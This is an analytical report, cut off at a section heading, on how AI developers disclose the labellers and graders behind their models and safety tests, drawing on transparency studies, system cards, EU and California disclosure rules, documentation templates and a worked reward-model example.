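Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected what developers published when they released a model, such as technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They counted everything from one launch as a single report, which gave them 186 reports from 54 developers, dated between 2018 and September 2025. They scored each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy, carbon emissions, and "data and content moderation labor".

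Scores ran from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it left the topic out or mentioned it only in general terms, 1 if it said only vaguely that the developer had looked into it, 2 if it gave concrete results but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand how the developer had reached its results.

Only 15 of the 186 reports, or 8.06 per cent, scored above 0 on labour. The other 92 per cent scored 0, the worst result of the seven topics, compared with 83 per cent on privacy and 50 per cent on sensitive content such as hate speech. The mean and variance that Reuel and colleagues published imply that ten of the 15 reports scored 1, two scored 2 and three scored 3. Only the five that scored 2 or 3, fewer than 3 per cent of all reports, therefore contained anything concrete about labour.

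Six developers earned all the points. Google and Cohere averaged 0.67 points per report, the non-profit Ai2 and the research collaboration BigScience 0.33, OpenAI 0.24 and Alibaba 0.20. The other 48 developers scored nothing, including Anthropic, with nine reports in the sample, Meta with eight and Mistral with eleven.

The average labour score also fell over time, from 0.35 in 2022 to 0.18 in 2023, 0.08 in 2024 and 0.06 in the first nine months of 2025. None of the 33 reports from the last two quarters scored a point. But these averages come from just 23 points in total, so adding or removing one detailed report would have changed the 2022 figure by up to 0.18. The mix of developers also changed from year to year.

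Developers sometimes publish more about a model months after its release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report and published fairness results a year and a half later. Reuel and colleagues found such later additions for each of the other six topics, but none for labour. They also found no outside evaluations of labour, partly because they searched for peer-reviewed evaluations and public rankings of particular models. Studies of a platform's workforce, such as Hara and colleagues' analysis of Mechanical Turk earnings, would not have qualified. Outsiders who interview labellers often can't tell which model the labellers worked on, so it is hard to see how anyone but the developer could supply the missing evaluations.

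### Working conditions and human feedback

Reuel and colleagues define the topic as the "working conditions" of the people who prepare data and moderate content, with wellbeing and fair pay as examples, so this count does not show that 92 per cent of developers hide their use of human feedback. A statement that paid contractors had compared 50,000 pairs of answers, for example, would disclose human feedback but would probably score 0. Some of the reports are also about early models that developers trained without any human feedback, so there was none to disclose.

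A developer could also score well without helping anyone judge a safety claim. In its report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that its contracts required vendors to pay data workers at least a local living wage. This is useful information, which Google's raters can compare with their payslips, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the raters could recognise dangerous medical advice.

The headline figure depends heavily on how the scorers distinguished a general mention (0) from a vague one (1). In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that it would work only with data platforms that shared its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices. The statement describes a policy but gives no evidence about how the platforms behave, so a strict scorer would reasonably give it a 0, while a more generous one might give it a 1. With only 15 reports above 0, a few decisions like this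 would change the result noticeably.

To test their scoring, Reuel and colleagues had two people independently score 20 of the release reports on all seven topics. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But if about 8 per cent of reports have something on labour, a sample of 20 should contain only one or two of them, so the test gives little evidence of how reliably the scorers judged that topic.

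This criticism is possible only because the researchers described their own labellers. In a few paragraphs, they reported that 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring, and they published the criteria and the rate of agreement. Developers could describe the people who grade their safety tests in about the same space.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The other study covers more specific questions. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on 100 indicators of transparency about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their main model, marking each indicator pass or fail.

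The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had made many indicators stricter since then.

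Twelve indicators deal with how a company acquires its data, and three of these are about data that people make for the model:

- What are the five largest sources of new human-generated data?
- What instructions does the company give for creating it?
- How does the company pay the workers, where are they, and what protections do they have?

The paper combines the twelve indicators into one percentage per company. The average was 31 per cent. Each company's percentage also limits the range of scores it could have received on the three questions about people.

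| Company | Data-acquisition score | Indicators passed, out of 12 | Possible passes on the three human-data indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Writer | 58% | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 33% | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Meta | 33% | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 25% | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% each | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 8% | 1 | 0 or 1 |
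| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% each | 0 each | 0 |

Meta can have passed two at most because, according to Wan and colleagues, it stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data. Anthropic can also have passed two at most, because one of its three points was for a different indicator. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores the company indicator by indicator, gives it that point for listing its methods of acquiring data. The list, which was enough to earn the point, comes from the Claude 4 card and includes public web pages, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

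At least four of the 13 companies therefore failed to answer at least two of the three questions. But a high score doesn't always mean a company has described its workers. In the 2024 edition, several companies told the researchers they used no human labour to create training data. If that is true, they have nothing more to disclose. The index is based on what companies say, not on inspections of their payrolls.

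The third question also combines several facts in one indicator. A company that named its workers' countries but not their pay would probably fail and get the same score as a company that had published nothing.

IBM passed all twelve of the index's indicators on acquiring data but scored nothing for labour in Reuel and colleagues' count. IBM probably provided the information in its report for the index but left it out of the documents that accompanied its models, so someone who read only those documents would have missed it. The index also shows that disclosure doesn't take very long, since companies had four weeks to prepare their answers and could ask for two more.

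Anthropic did not write its own report, which probably lowered its score. Companies that wrote one could reveal facts that were not in public documents, and on average they scored about twice as high as the others. Poor searching is a less likely explanation for the low scores. The researchers also had an AI agent search the websites of the six companies that had not sent reports. The agent found plenty of extra information about how companies distribute and monitor their models, but on data, computing power and the other ingredients of a model, it added information for only half an indicator per company.

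The home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) dates the latest edition to December 2025. That edition scores models such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which the companies have since replaced. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

The index has a more serious limitation for judging safety claims. Its three questions are about the data that goes into a model, and none of the 100 indicators covers who graded the safety tests or how often the graders agreed. To pass the indicator on whether outsiders can repeat its risk tests, a company must publish its code and prompts, and only IBM did. If people graded the answers, an outsider would also need the grading instructions and suitable graders to repeat the test.

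The scores for risk also show that a company can be open about its safety tests without being open about labour. OpenAI and Anthropic each passed three of the five indicators on risks and four of the five on safeguards. Only IBM did better on risks, and no company did better on safeguards. But OpenAI passed only one of the twelve indicators on acquiring data, and Anthropic passed three. Both companies publish their test results in some detail but very little about the people whose judgements shaped their models.

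### Two sentences in 200 pages

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains two sentences about crowd workers. The card lists three of their tasks: choosing between the model's answers, evaluating its safety and attacking it to find weaknesses.

These two sentences in the card show that crowd workers contribute both to the model's training, through their preferences, and to the evidence that it is safe. As the painkiller example showed, a test can miss the same dangers as the training did if graders and labellers have the same gaps in their knowledge. The sentences don't show whether Anthropic keeps the two groups apart, as OpenAI tried to do for InstructGPT by hiring separate labellers. They also don't give the number of workers, their countries, their instructions, their pay or how often they agreed.

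Anthropic describes some of its expert testers more fully, with good reason, because an expert's qualifications are part of the evidence. A biologist's conclusion that a model's instructions for growing a virus would not work is worth much more than the same conclusion from someone who had never been in a laboratory. But the same reasoning applies to crowd workers who evaluate safety. It matters whether the person who approved an answer about painkillers had any medical training. The difference in treatment also fits Daston's observation that people stop regarding work as thought once low-status workers do it. The cards alone can't show which explanation is right.

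OpenAI divides the information between the GPT-6 Astra card and a separate summary of training content. Neither document gives the number of people who helped to train the model or the instructions OpenAI gave them.

Google's public position is harder to describe because how much it discloses varies from one source to another. Its early promise of a living wage went further than the other two companies' statements about pay, and it earned almost half of all the points for labour in Reuel and colleagues' count. But in its report for the 2025 index, Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 30 of the 100 indicators.

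The three companies also describe their suppliers without naming them. Anthropic refers to "data-labeling services", while OpenAI and Google refer to vendors. Outsiders know mainly from journalists and workers that Sama labelled text for OpenAI and that GlobalLogic's staff rate Gemini. A supplier's name can be more useful to an investigator than a headcount, because the investigator can then look for former workers, ask what instructions they had, and compare their answers with what the developer published.

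Researchers have begun to study the system cards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews the card for an earlier pair of models and compares it with four older Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers examined how transparent the cards were and how far outsiders could verify them. A review like this can point out that a card gives no agreement rate for its graders, but only the developer can supply the missing figure.

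### Less detail than in 2022

Developers used to publish more about their labellers. The best example is the InstructGPT paper, which named OpenAI's suppliers, included the labellers' instructions and reported a survey of their age, nationality and education. It also reported that labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

Anthropic was similarly open that year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues explained that they had deliberately let crowd workers use their own idea of what was helpful. They also reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The company published a large set of the workers' choices, so anyone could collect new judgements on the same answers and compare.

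| Document | What it contains about ordinary labellers | Instructions and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper (OpenAI, 2022) | About 40 contractors, mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, hired through Upwork and Scale AI | Instructions published; about 73% agreement |
| Helpful and harmless assistant paper (Anthropic, 2022) | Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Instructions published; about 63% agreement with researchers |
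| GPT-4 system card (OpenAI, 2023) | Annotators get a market wage and may refuse unpleasant tasks | Neither |
| Claude 4 system card (Anthropic, 2025) | Labelling services and paid contractors; a commitment to fair pay | Neither |
| GPT-6 Astra card and training summary (OpenAI, 2026) | Vendors and experienced professionals, in the summary only | Neither for training data |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card (Anthropic, 2026) | Three tasks that crowd workers do | Neither |

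This comparison is a little unfair to the later documents. The two from 2022 are research papers about a new method, and readers expect such papers to explain how the data was collected, whereas a system card accompanies a product. Comparing cards with cards shows a smaller difference. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers has hardly changed since Claude 4. OpenAI's cards do contain less than before. The GPT-4 card included a short passage on annotators' pay and rights, and described more than 50 outside experts who had attacked the model. OpenAI also warned that these experts were likely to have ties to Western, English-speaking countries, which might have affected the problems they found.

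Much of the loss seems to have happened because developers stopped publishing the kind of document that used to contain the details. Meta, for example, wrote a long technical report for Llama 2 in 2023 but none for Llama 4, and in the 2025 index it lost the point for its data-creation instructions. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset or trained the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

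The omission matters more now than it would have in 2022, because developers now use the cards to justify releasing models that hundreds of millions of people will use. Other scientists can test a method in a research paper by reproducing it, but nobody outside the company can rebuild a frontier model to check what its card says. Some of the missing figures may matter less than they did, though. If software now does much of the work that contractors did for InstructGPT, an agreement rate for human labellers would describe a smaller part of the training, and readers would need to know how much of the feedback came from people to judge how much the rate mattered.

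### Mostly omissions

No passage in the table contains a false claim about labour like those the SEC found in Presto's filings. Both companies acknowledge that people do some of the work. But neither of the two large studies would have caught a false claim, since both score whether a developer published something, not whether it was true. The companies that reported to the 2024 index that they used no human labour may well have been right. To find out, someone would have to look for workers whose contracts or payslips proved otherwise.

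Omission is the right description for most of what is missing, though it takes different forms:

- **OpenAI.** The training section of the GPT-6 Astra card omits the labellers altogether. The company's own training summary proves that they exist, so this is a clear omission from the card. It is a partial one from OpenAI's public account as a whole.
- **Anthropic.** It mentions the workers and their tasks and omits nearly everything an outsider would need to assess their judgements.
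- **Meta.** It used to disclose its instructions for creating data and no longer does. The earlier disclosure makes it hard to argue that publishing them was impossible.
- **Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.** They passed none of the twelve indicators on acquiring data. This shows that they are secretive about data in general, but silence doesn't prove that anyone did the work. An investigator would first need other evidence of labellers, such as job advertisements or testimony.

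An open refusal to disclose is better than silence, because readers then know there is a gap and can ask why. Amazon acknowledged in its report for the index that it did not disclose information for 33 of the indicators. Few people who use a company's chatbot will read such a report, though, and the same acknowledgement in a system card would reach many more of them.

Abstraction is harder to identify in a document than in an interface such as Mechanical Turk's. The phrase "data-labeling services" comes close to it by listing people as a source alongside a web crawler, but the next words are "and paid contractors", so it would be a stretch to call this misleading. A safety score is a more serious candidate. If a card reports that a model gave harmful answers 2 per cent of the time, the figure looks like an automated measurement. A program may have graded the answers, but the figure may also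 combine the opinions of 30 people who disagreed about a fifth of them. Whether the score conceals human labour depends on what the developer says about the graders elsewhere in the card.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic gives the broadest reason for withholding information. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, it uses the same sentence to say that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages". A competitor might learn something from Anthropic's detailed instructions to labellers, but a standard reply does not explain what disclosure would put at risk in any particular case.

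Google's reasons are more specific. It cites data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples for a model to learn from, as a reason not to disclose its training data or how it acquires it. An attacker who knew which firm supplied Google's labels could apply for a job there to do this. That is a fair reason to keep suppliers' names and detailed instructions out of public documents, but not to withhold the rate at which graders agreed on a finished test, because an attacker couldn't use that number.

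Google also argues that facts about computing power which seem harmless individually can reveal a company's methods when rivals put them together. The same could be true of labour if a company revealed that it had just hired 400 chemists and 20 lawyers. But the information loses much of its value to competitors once the model is released, so a developer could publish the figures then or some months later.

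IBM's perfect score on acquiring data shows that a company can answer all three questions about human-made data and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency is largely an organisational choice. IBM may find disclosure easier than Anthropic or OpenAI would, because its model is much smaller and it has less of a lead to protect. It also sells to other companies, which have reason to ask where the data came from because they take on some of the risk when they build products on somebody else's model. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

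Some companies gave more mundane reasons for not taking part in the index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that such transparency was inappropriate for a company with business customers, and a third that its staff were too busy. The second reason is difficult to accept, because the top-scoring company also has business customers.

Reuel and colleagues asked ten people with experience of AI evaluation why developers report so little. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two in academia and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and seven were in the United States, so their views may not be typical. Several thought labour deserved more attention. One company employee called it a matter "of the highest importance" that people typically overlook.

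They gave different explanations for the neglect. An employee who evaluates models for a French company said there were no meaningful tests for most social impacts and that designing new ones took a lot of time. This is a good explanation for the lack of data on workers' wellbeing, which is difficult to measure, but a poor one for the lack of a headcount. Reuel and colleagues give "how many labellers from which countries" worked on which tasks as an example of what outsiders need, and a developer or its suppliers should be able to get that from their invoices. A member of a non-profit mentioned a shortage of research staff, which is more convincing for a small organisation than for Google.

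Fear of embarrassment may also discourage disclosure. An employee of a Canadian company said that firms avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The employee was not discussing labour, but developers who have read about Sama's workers in Kenya might feel the same way about publishing pay. Publishing it would also bring them little commercial benefit. An employee who works on model design at an American company said that evaluations of social impact often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect the company's business figures, "or if regulation forces us".

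## Legal texts and templates: what developers must disclose about human labour

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models. California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Neither rule requires developers to state how many people labelled the data, where they worked, what they earned or how often they agreed with one another. The most direct request for information about labelling is in a form that only regulators can see.

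### Three audiences in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models prepare technical documentation for regulators, a shorter version for companies that build products on the model, and a summary of training content for the public.

The regulators' version must cover the items in the AI Act's *Annex XI*. These include the type and origin of the data, the number of data points and how the developer "obtained and selected" the data, but not who labelled it. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also describe their evaluation methods, red-teaming and alignment training in detail. The annex doesn't list the people who graded the safety tests, though they would fit naturally here, so a developer could describe its criteria and metrics at length without revealing whether doctors or students applied them.

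Annex XII of the AI Act lists the information that business customers receive. This includes the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it, but again nothing about labellers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act, goes a little further. Its documentation form has an entry for the "methods and resources used to annotate data". "Resources" could mean 400 labellers in Nairobi or a software licence, and the recommended 300 words must also cover how the developer obtained and selected all its other data. By contrast, developers must give the energy used in training to two significant figures. The form's sample description of a training process includes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" but no information about the people who supplied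 those preferences.

Regulators see the annotation entry only if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. The request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and the officials who receive the answer must keep it confidential. Customers don't get this entry, but they can ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories should normally reply within 14 days. A hospital that wants to build a chatbot could reasonably use this right to ask who judged the model's medical answers, though the developer could still invoke trade secrets.

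Developers must disclose much less to the public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. Human feedback goes in the section "Other sources of data", alongside digitised books and pictures. The developer ticks yes or no and, if yes, writes a "narrative description". A sentence such as "Paid contractors compared pairs of the model's answers" would probably be enough.

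Other parts of the template are stricter. A large developer has to list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content. The developer also has to name any AI model that supplied the feedback, provided the model is on the market, but doesn't have to name the firm that employed any people who supplied it.

This is partly because the Commission designed the template largely to help copyright holders and people whose personal data developers had used enforce their rights, and a labeller's instructions don't help with that. But in its notice, the Commission also justifies the summary as a way to help researchers evaluate a model's limitations and risks, and the section on human feedback has too little detail for that.

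### Two laws in California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law lists twelve items, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels, so it could write "preferences between two answers" without mentioning the people who expressed them.

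Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace how the bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. After industry objections, "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary", and developers could give the number of data points as a general range. The California Labor Federation supported the bill mainly out of concern that employers might use AI to hire and assess staff, rather than concern for the workers who train AI systems.

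SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers safety rather than data. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and with each new frontier model they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. That last item covers organisations a developer brings in to test its model, but probably not a vendor's staff who mark answers. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be penalised for claiming that virologists had graded a bioweapons test when students had done it, but probably not for failing to mention the graders.

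SB 53 protects whistleblowers too, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A labeller who works for a subcontractor would rarely qualify.

### Voluntary forms

Researchers have been writing better questions for years. Datasheets for Datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a questionnaire for dataset creators. It asks who collected the data (for example, students, crowd workers or contractors) and how much they were paid.

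CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is the most demanding of these forms on label quality. It covers the labellers' exact instructions and pay, how the creators chose them, what is known about their backgrounds, and any patterns in their disagreements. It also covers how individual answers became the final label, information that a Mechanical Turk requester lost by storing only the winning vote.

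The Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, a draft from a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, focuses on working conditions. A company would report whether it pays a living wage, whether that wage covers time spent reading instructions, where its workers are, what share came through platforms, and how they can contest rejected work. The template counts red-teaming as data work, so it covers some of the people who test models as well as those who help train them. It has no question about how often labellers agreed with each other.

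The newest of these forms comes from a July 2026 draft by NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes fields for labelling guidelines, the role of annotators and the "methodology regarding inter-annotator agreement". Amironesei had also worked on CrowdWorkSheets. The draft recommends these fields but doesn't require them, and a developer could fill in the last one by describing how it measured agreement without reporting how much it found. The draft has no field for pay. It does cover data for evaluating models as well as for training them, so a developer that followed it would document its safety tests in the same way.

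| Text | Who sees the answer | Number of labellers | Location | Instructions | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | Regulators, on request | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Business customers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code of Practice form | Regulators, on request | Only as part of "methods and resources" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| EU public summary | Public | No | No | No | No | No |
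| AB 2013 | Public | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | Public; some reports to the state only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Datasheets for Datasets | Anyone the creator gives it to | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Anyone the creator gives it to | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnership on AI template | Public, if the company publishes it | Shares by type of contract | Yes | Whether they exist and how the company tests them | Yes | No |
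| NIST draft | Public, if the developer publishes it | No | No | Yes | No | Method only |

### A worked example

Suppose a developer collects 50,000 preference judgements for a chatbot. Labellers see a question with two answers and pick the better one. One person judges each of 40,000 pairs, and five people judge each of another 2,000. The developer then fills in CrowdWorkSheets. All the developer's answers below are invented.

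| Topic | The developer's answer | What an outside safety assessor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 250 people, 160 in Kenya and 90 in the Philippines; all worked in English; two had medical training | Test medical questions and other languages first |
| Instructions | Changed after 20,000 judgements; the new version favours answers that recommend seeing a doctor | Check whether the model now gives this advice while getting the facts wrong |
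| Agreement | 74 per cent overall, 55 per cent on medical questions | Give little weight to the medical preferences |
| From answers to labels | Majority vote where five people judged; otherwise one person's choice | Treat about 95 per cent of the labels as one person's opinion |
| Pay | $5 an hour, at two minutes per comparison | Re-judge a sample of the longest answers without a time limit |
| Risks to labellers | Could skip violent material; skipped 12 per cent of it | Look for gaps in how the model handles violence |
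| Platform | An outsourcing firm; labellers sent questions to team leaders | Find former workers and ask how the rules worked in practice |

The agreement figures are the most useful. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, so the overall rate of 74 per cent is almost halfway from chance to perfect agreement, while the 55 per cent rate for painkillers is only a tenth of the way. A reader who saw only the overall figure would wrongly assume the labellers were reasonably reliable on painkillers.

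An assessor can learn more from the time allowed for each comparison than from the hourly wage, which is the least useful entry. Two minutes, for example, may be too short to check a long answer about drug interactions.

CrowdWorkSheets still leaves out whether any of the 250 labellers also graded the chatbot's safety tests because, like the other dataset forms, it describes one dataset at a time. The assessor would need a second form for the safety tests, with enough detail about the graders to compare the two groups.

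### Who has published an EU summary

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for the training-content summaries required by the EU in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They used search engines, chatbots, model repositories and companies' legal pages. They found four summaries, all from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a Microsoft file that resembled a summary but didn't claim to be one.

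The Swiss summary, for a family of models called Apertus, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency. Microsoft's file scored 33 per cent. The scores come from 242 checks built around the template, so a developer could do well while publishing nothing about its labellers beyond what the template requires. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, which is less convincing than two independent gradings. Still, the finding that the largest developers had published nothing doesn't depend on the scoring.

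Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began, so some of the missing summaries were not yet due. That later deadline doesn't apply to GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, which were released after it began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces the short passages about training data that their developers published instead. OpenAI refers to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Mistral doesn't mention labellers. Google lists data that comes "directly from its workforce", which may or may not include the GlobalLogic raters, who are not Google employees.

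OpenAI's statement for California, which Shen and colleagues quote, uses almost the same sentence as the GPT-5 system card, so the new legal duty led to no new information about the trainers.

In March 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers still had not published a summary. They suspected companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the rule. Open Future, a European think tank, suggests that each was also waiting for a competitor to publish first. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

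OpenAI has since published its training summary for GPT-6 Astra. It briefly mentions vendors and professionals, which is roughly all that the template requires about human feedback. Even if every developer complied fully, a safety assessor could confirm that people did the work but would learn little else.

### Three fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure rules for AI data often fail, and describe three fallacies behind the rules, each a gap that lawmakers overlook.

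The **specification gap** is the difference between what a rule is for and what it makes companies disclose. For example, a statement that training data "may include" copyrighted work doesn't tell a novelist whether a developer used her book. To protect workers, Shen and colleagues want the law to require developers to disclose who labelled their data and how they were paid. This would help customers choose fairly made products and help regulators detect forced or child labour. But their list of what someone would need to judge data quality covers how the developer collected and processed the data, not who labelled it. A law based on their proposals could therefore leave a specification gap too. Developers might have to disclose that labellers earned $15 an hour, but not that they agreed on medical questions barely more often than chance.

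The **enforcement gap** is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement under California's consumer law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. Someone also has to check that published statements are true. They note that American food labels, a popular model for AI transparency, have had this problem for decades. In 1994, 48 per cent of products sampled by the government misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up random checks.

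Questioning a chatbot can't reveal what its labellers earned, so Shen and colleagues expect regulators to rely on complaints from workers and vendors. This safeguard is weak because many workers don't know whose model they are training. A labeller at Mercor who read a false statement about pay might not realise it was about her. Agreement rates are easier to verify, because an auditor with access to the individual judgements can recalculate them and ask new people to judge a sample.

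The **impact gap** occurs when companies disclose accurate information but nothing changes. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies can also adapt in unhelpful ways. After the United States required sesame on allergy labels, some food companies began declaring it in more products because over-reporting carried less risk. A developer could similarly make the true but useless statement that its labellers "may be located in any country".

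This gap seems smaller for safety assessment than for consumer choice. Few people will pick a chatbot by its agreement rate, but a handful of competent assessors could use the figure to decide what to test. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules with these intermediaries in mind.

### The case for telling only regulators

xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it destroys trade secrets and forces the company to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. Its complaint describes the law as giving competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, and argues that it is unclear how the information would help consumers. Industry lobbyists had made a similar point about competition while the bill was before the legislature.

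Open Future replies that proper summaries would expose no real secrets, because all the large developers train on much the same public internet. That may be true of web pages, but developers commission human feedback for their own models, so the companies' argument is stronger for that feedback than for scraped data.

Confidential reporting also has an advantage for safety, because a regulator could receive the full instructions, the vendors' names and the individual judgements, which companies are unlikely to publish. But under the EU code, the regulator receives these only if an official asks for them. Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have enough AI experts to check what they receive. Labellers, who might notice a mistake in the report, would never see it.

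Developers could instead publish the facts that give no secrets away, such as agreement rates, and send the rest to regulators in confidence. SB 53 already lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published safety documents. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

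## Experiments: how the choice of labellers changes a model

A safety assessor would gain little from knowing who the labellers were if any competent group would have produced the same chatbot. Researchers can test this by training models on different people's feedback and comparing the results. They have found mostly small differences between groups of labellers, and larger ones from the way researchers combined the labellers' answers.

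### From a pool of labellers to a score

Ouyang and colleagues describe how a reward model's scores relate to people's choices: the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. As a probability, this is the logistic function of the difference:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

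Suppose a chatbot produces two answers to a question about painkillers. The cautious one tells the user to ask a pharmacist first, and the other answers directly. Suppose also that people in group X choose the cautious answer 70 per cent of the time and people in group Y choose it 30 per cent of the time. The developer hires from both groups, and the reward model learns only from their choices.

| Labellers | Choices for the cautious answer | Score difference |
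|---|---|---|
| All from group X | 70% | +0.85 |
| Three-quarters X | 60% | +0.41 |
| Half X, half Y | 50% | 0 |
| One-quarter X | 40% | −0.41 |
| All from group Y | 30% | −0.85 |

With three-quarters of the labellers from group X, the cautious answer wins 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent of the time and scores 0.41 higher than the other answer. With one-quarter from group X, it scores 0.41 lower. Training would push the chatbot towards caution in the first case and away from it in the second, although nobody made an error and everyone had the same instructions. With an even split, training would push it neither way, however many judgements the developer buys.

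Training can also exaggerate a narrow majority. A number called beta sets the size of the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. If training ran until no further improvement was possible, it would multiply the odds of the cautious answer by e^(score difference / beta). With a beta of 0.1, a chatbot that started by giving both answers equally often would end up giving the cautious answer 98 per cent of the time with the first pool and 2 per cent with the second. Real training usually stops earlier, so the swing would be smaller.

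All this depends on the groups answering very differently. If group X chose the cautious answer 62 per cent of the time and group Y 58 per cent, any mixture of the two would produce much the same chatbot. How much real groups differ has to be measured by experiment.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

In an early test of this in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the group left out 69.6 per cent of the time, so it hardly mattered which labellers within this pool OpenAI used. There was little room to do better, because the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

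The pool of labellers was narrow. Candidates took a screening test that compared their judgements with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement on which texts were sensitive. Only 19 labellers answered the voluntary survey about their backgrounds, and three-quarters of those were under 35. The separate labellers who checked the finished model took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another slightly more often (77 per cent) than the screened labellers did, so screening alone can't explain why both groups liked the same model. Nobody compared labellers by occupation or nationality.

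The instructions may have influenced the model more than the choice of labellers did. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the final model. It also told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers didn't test their suspicion by training a second model on different instructions.

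### How much people differ

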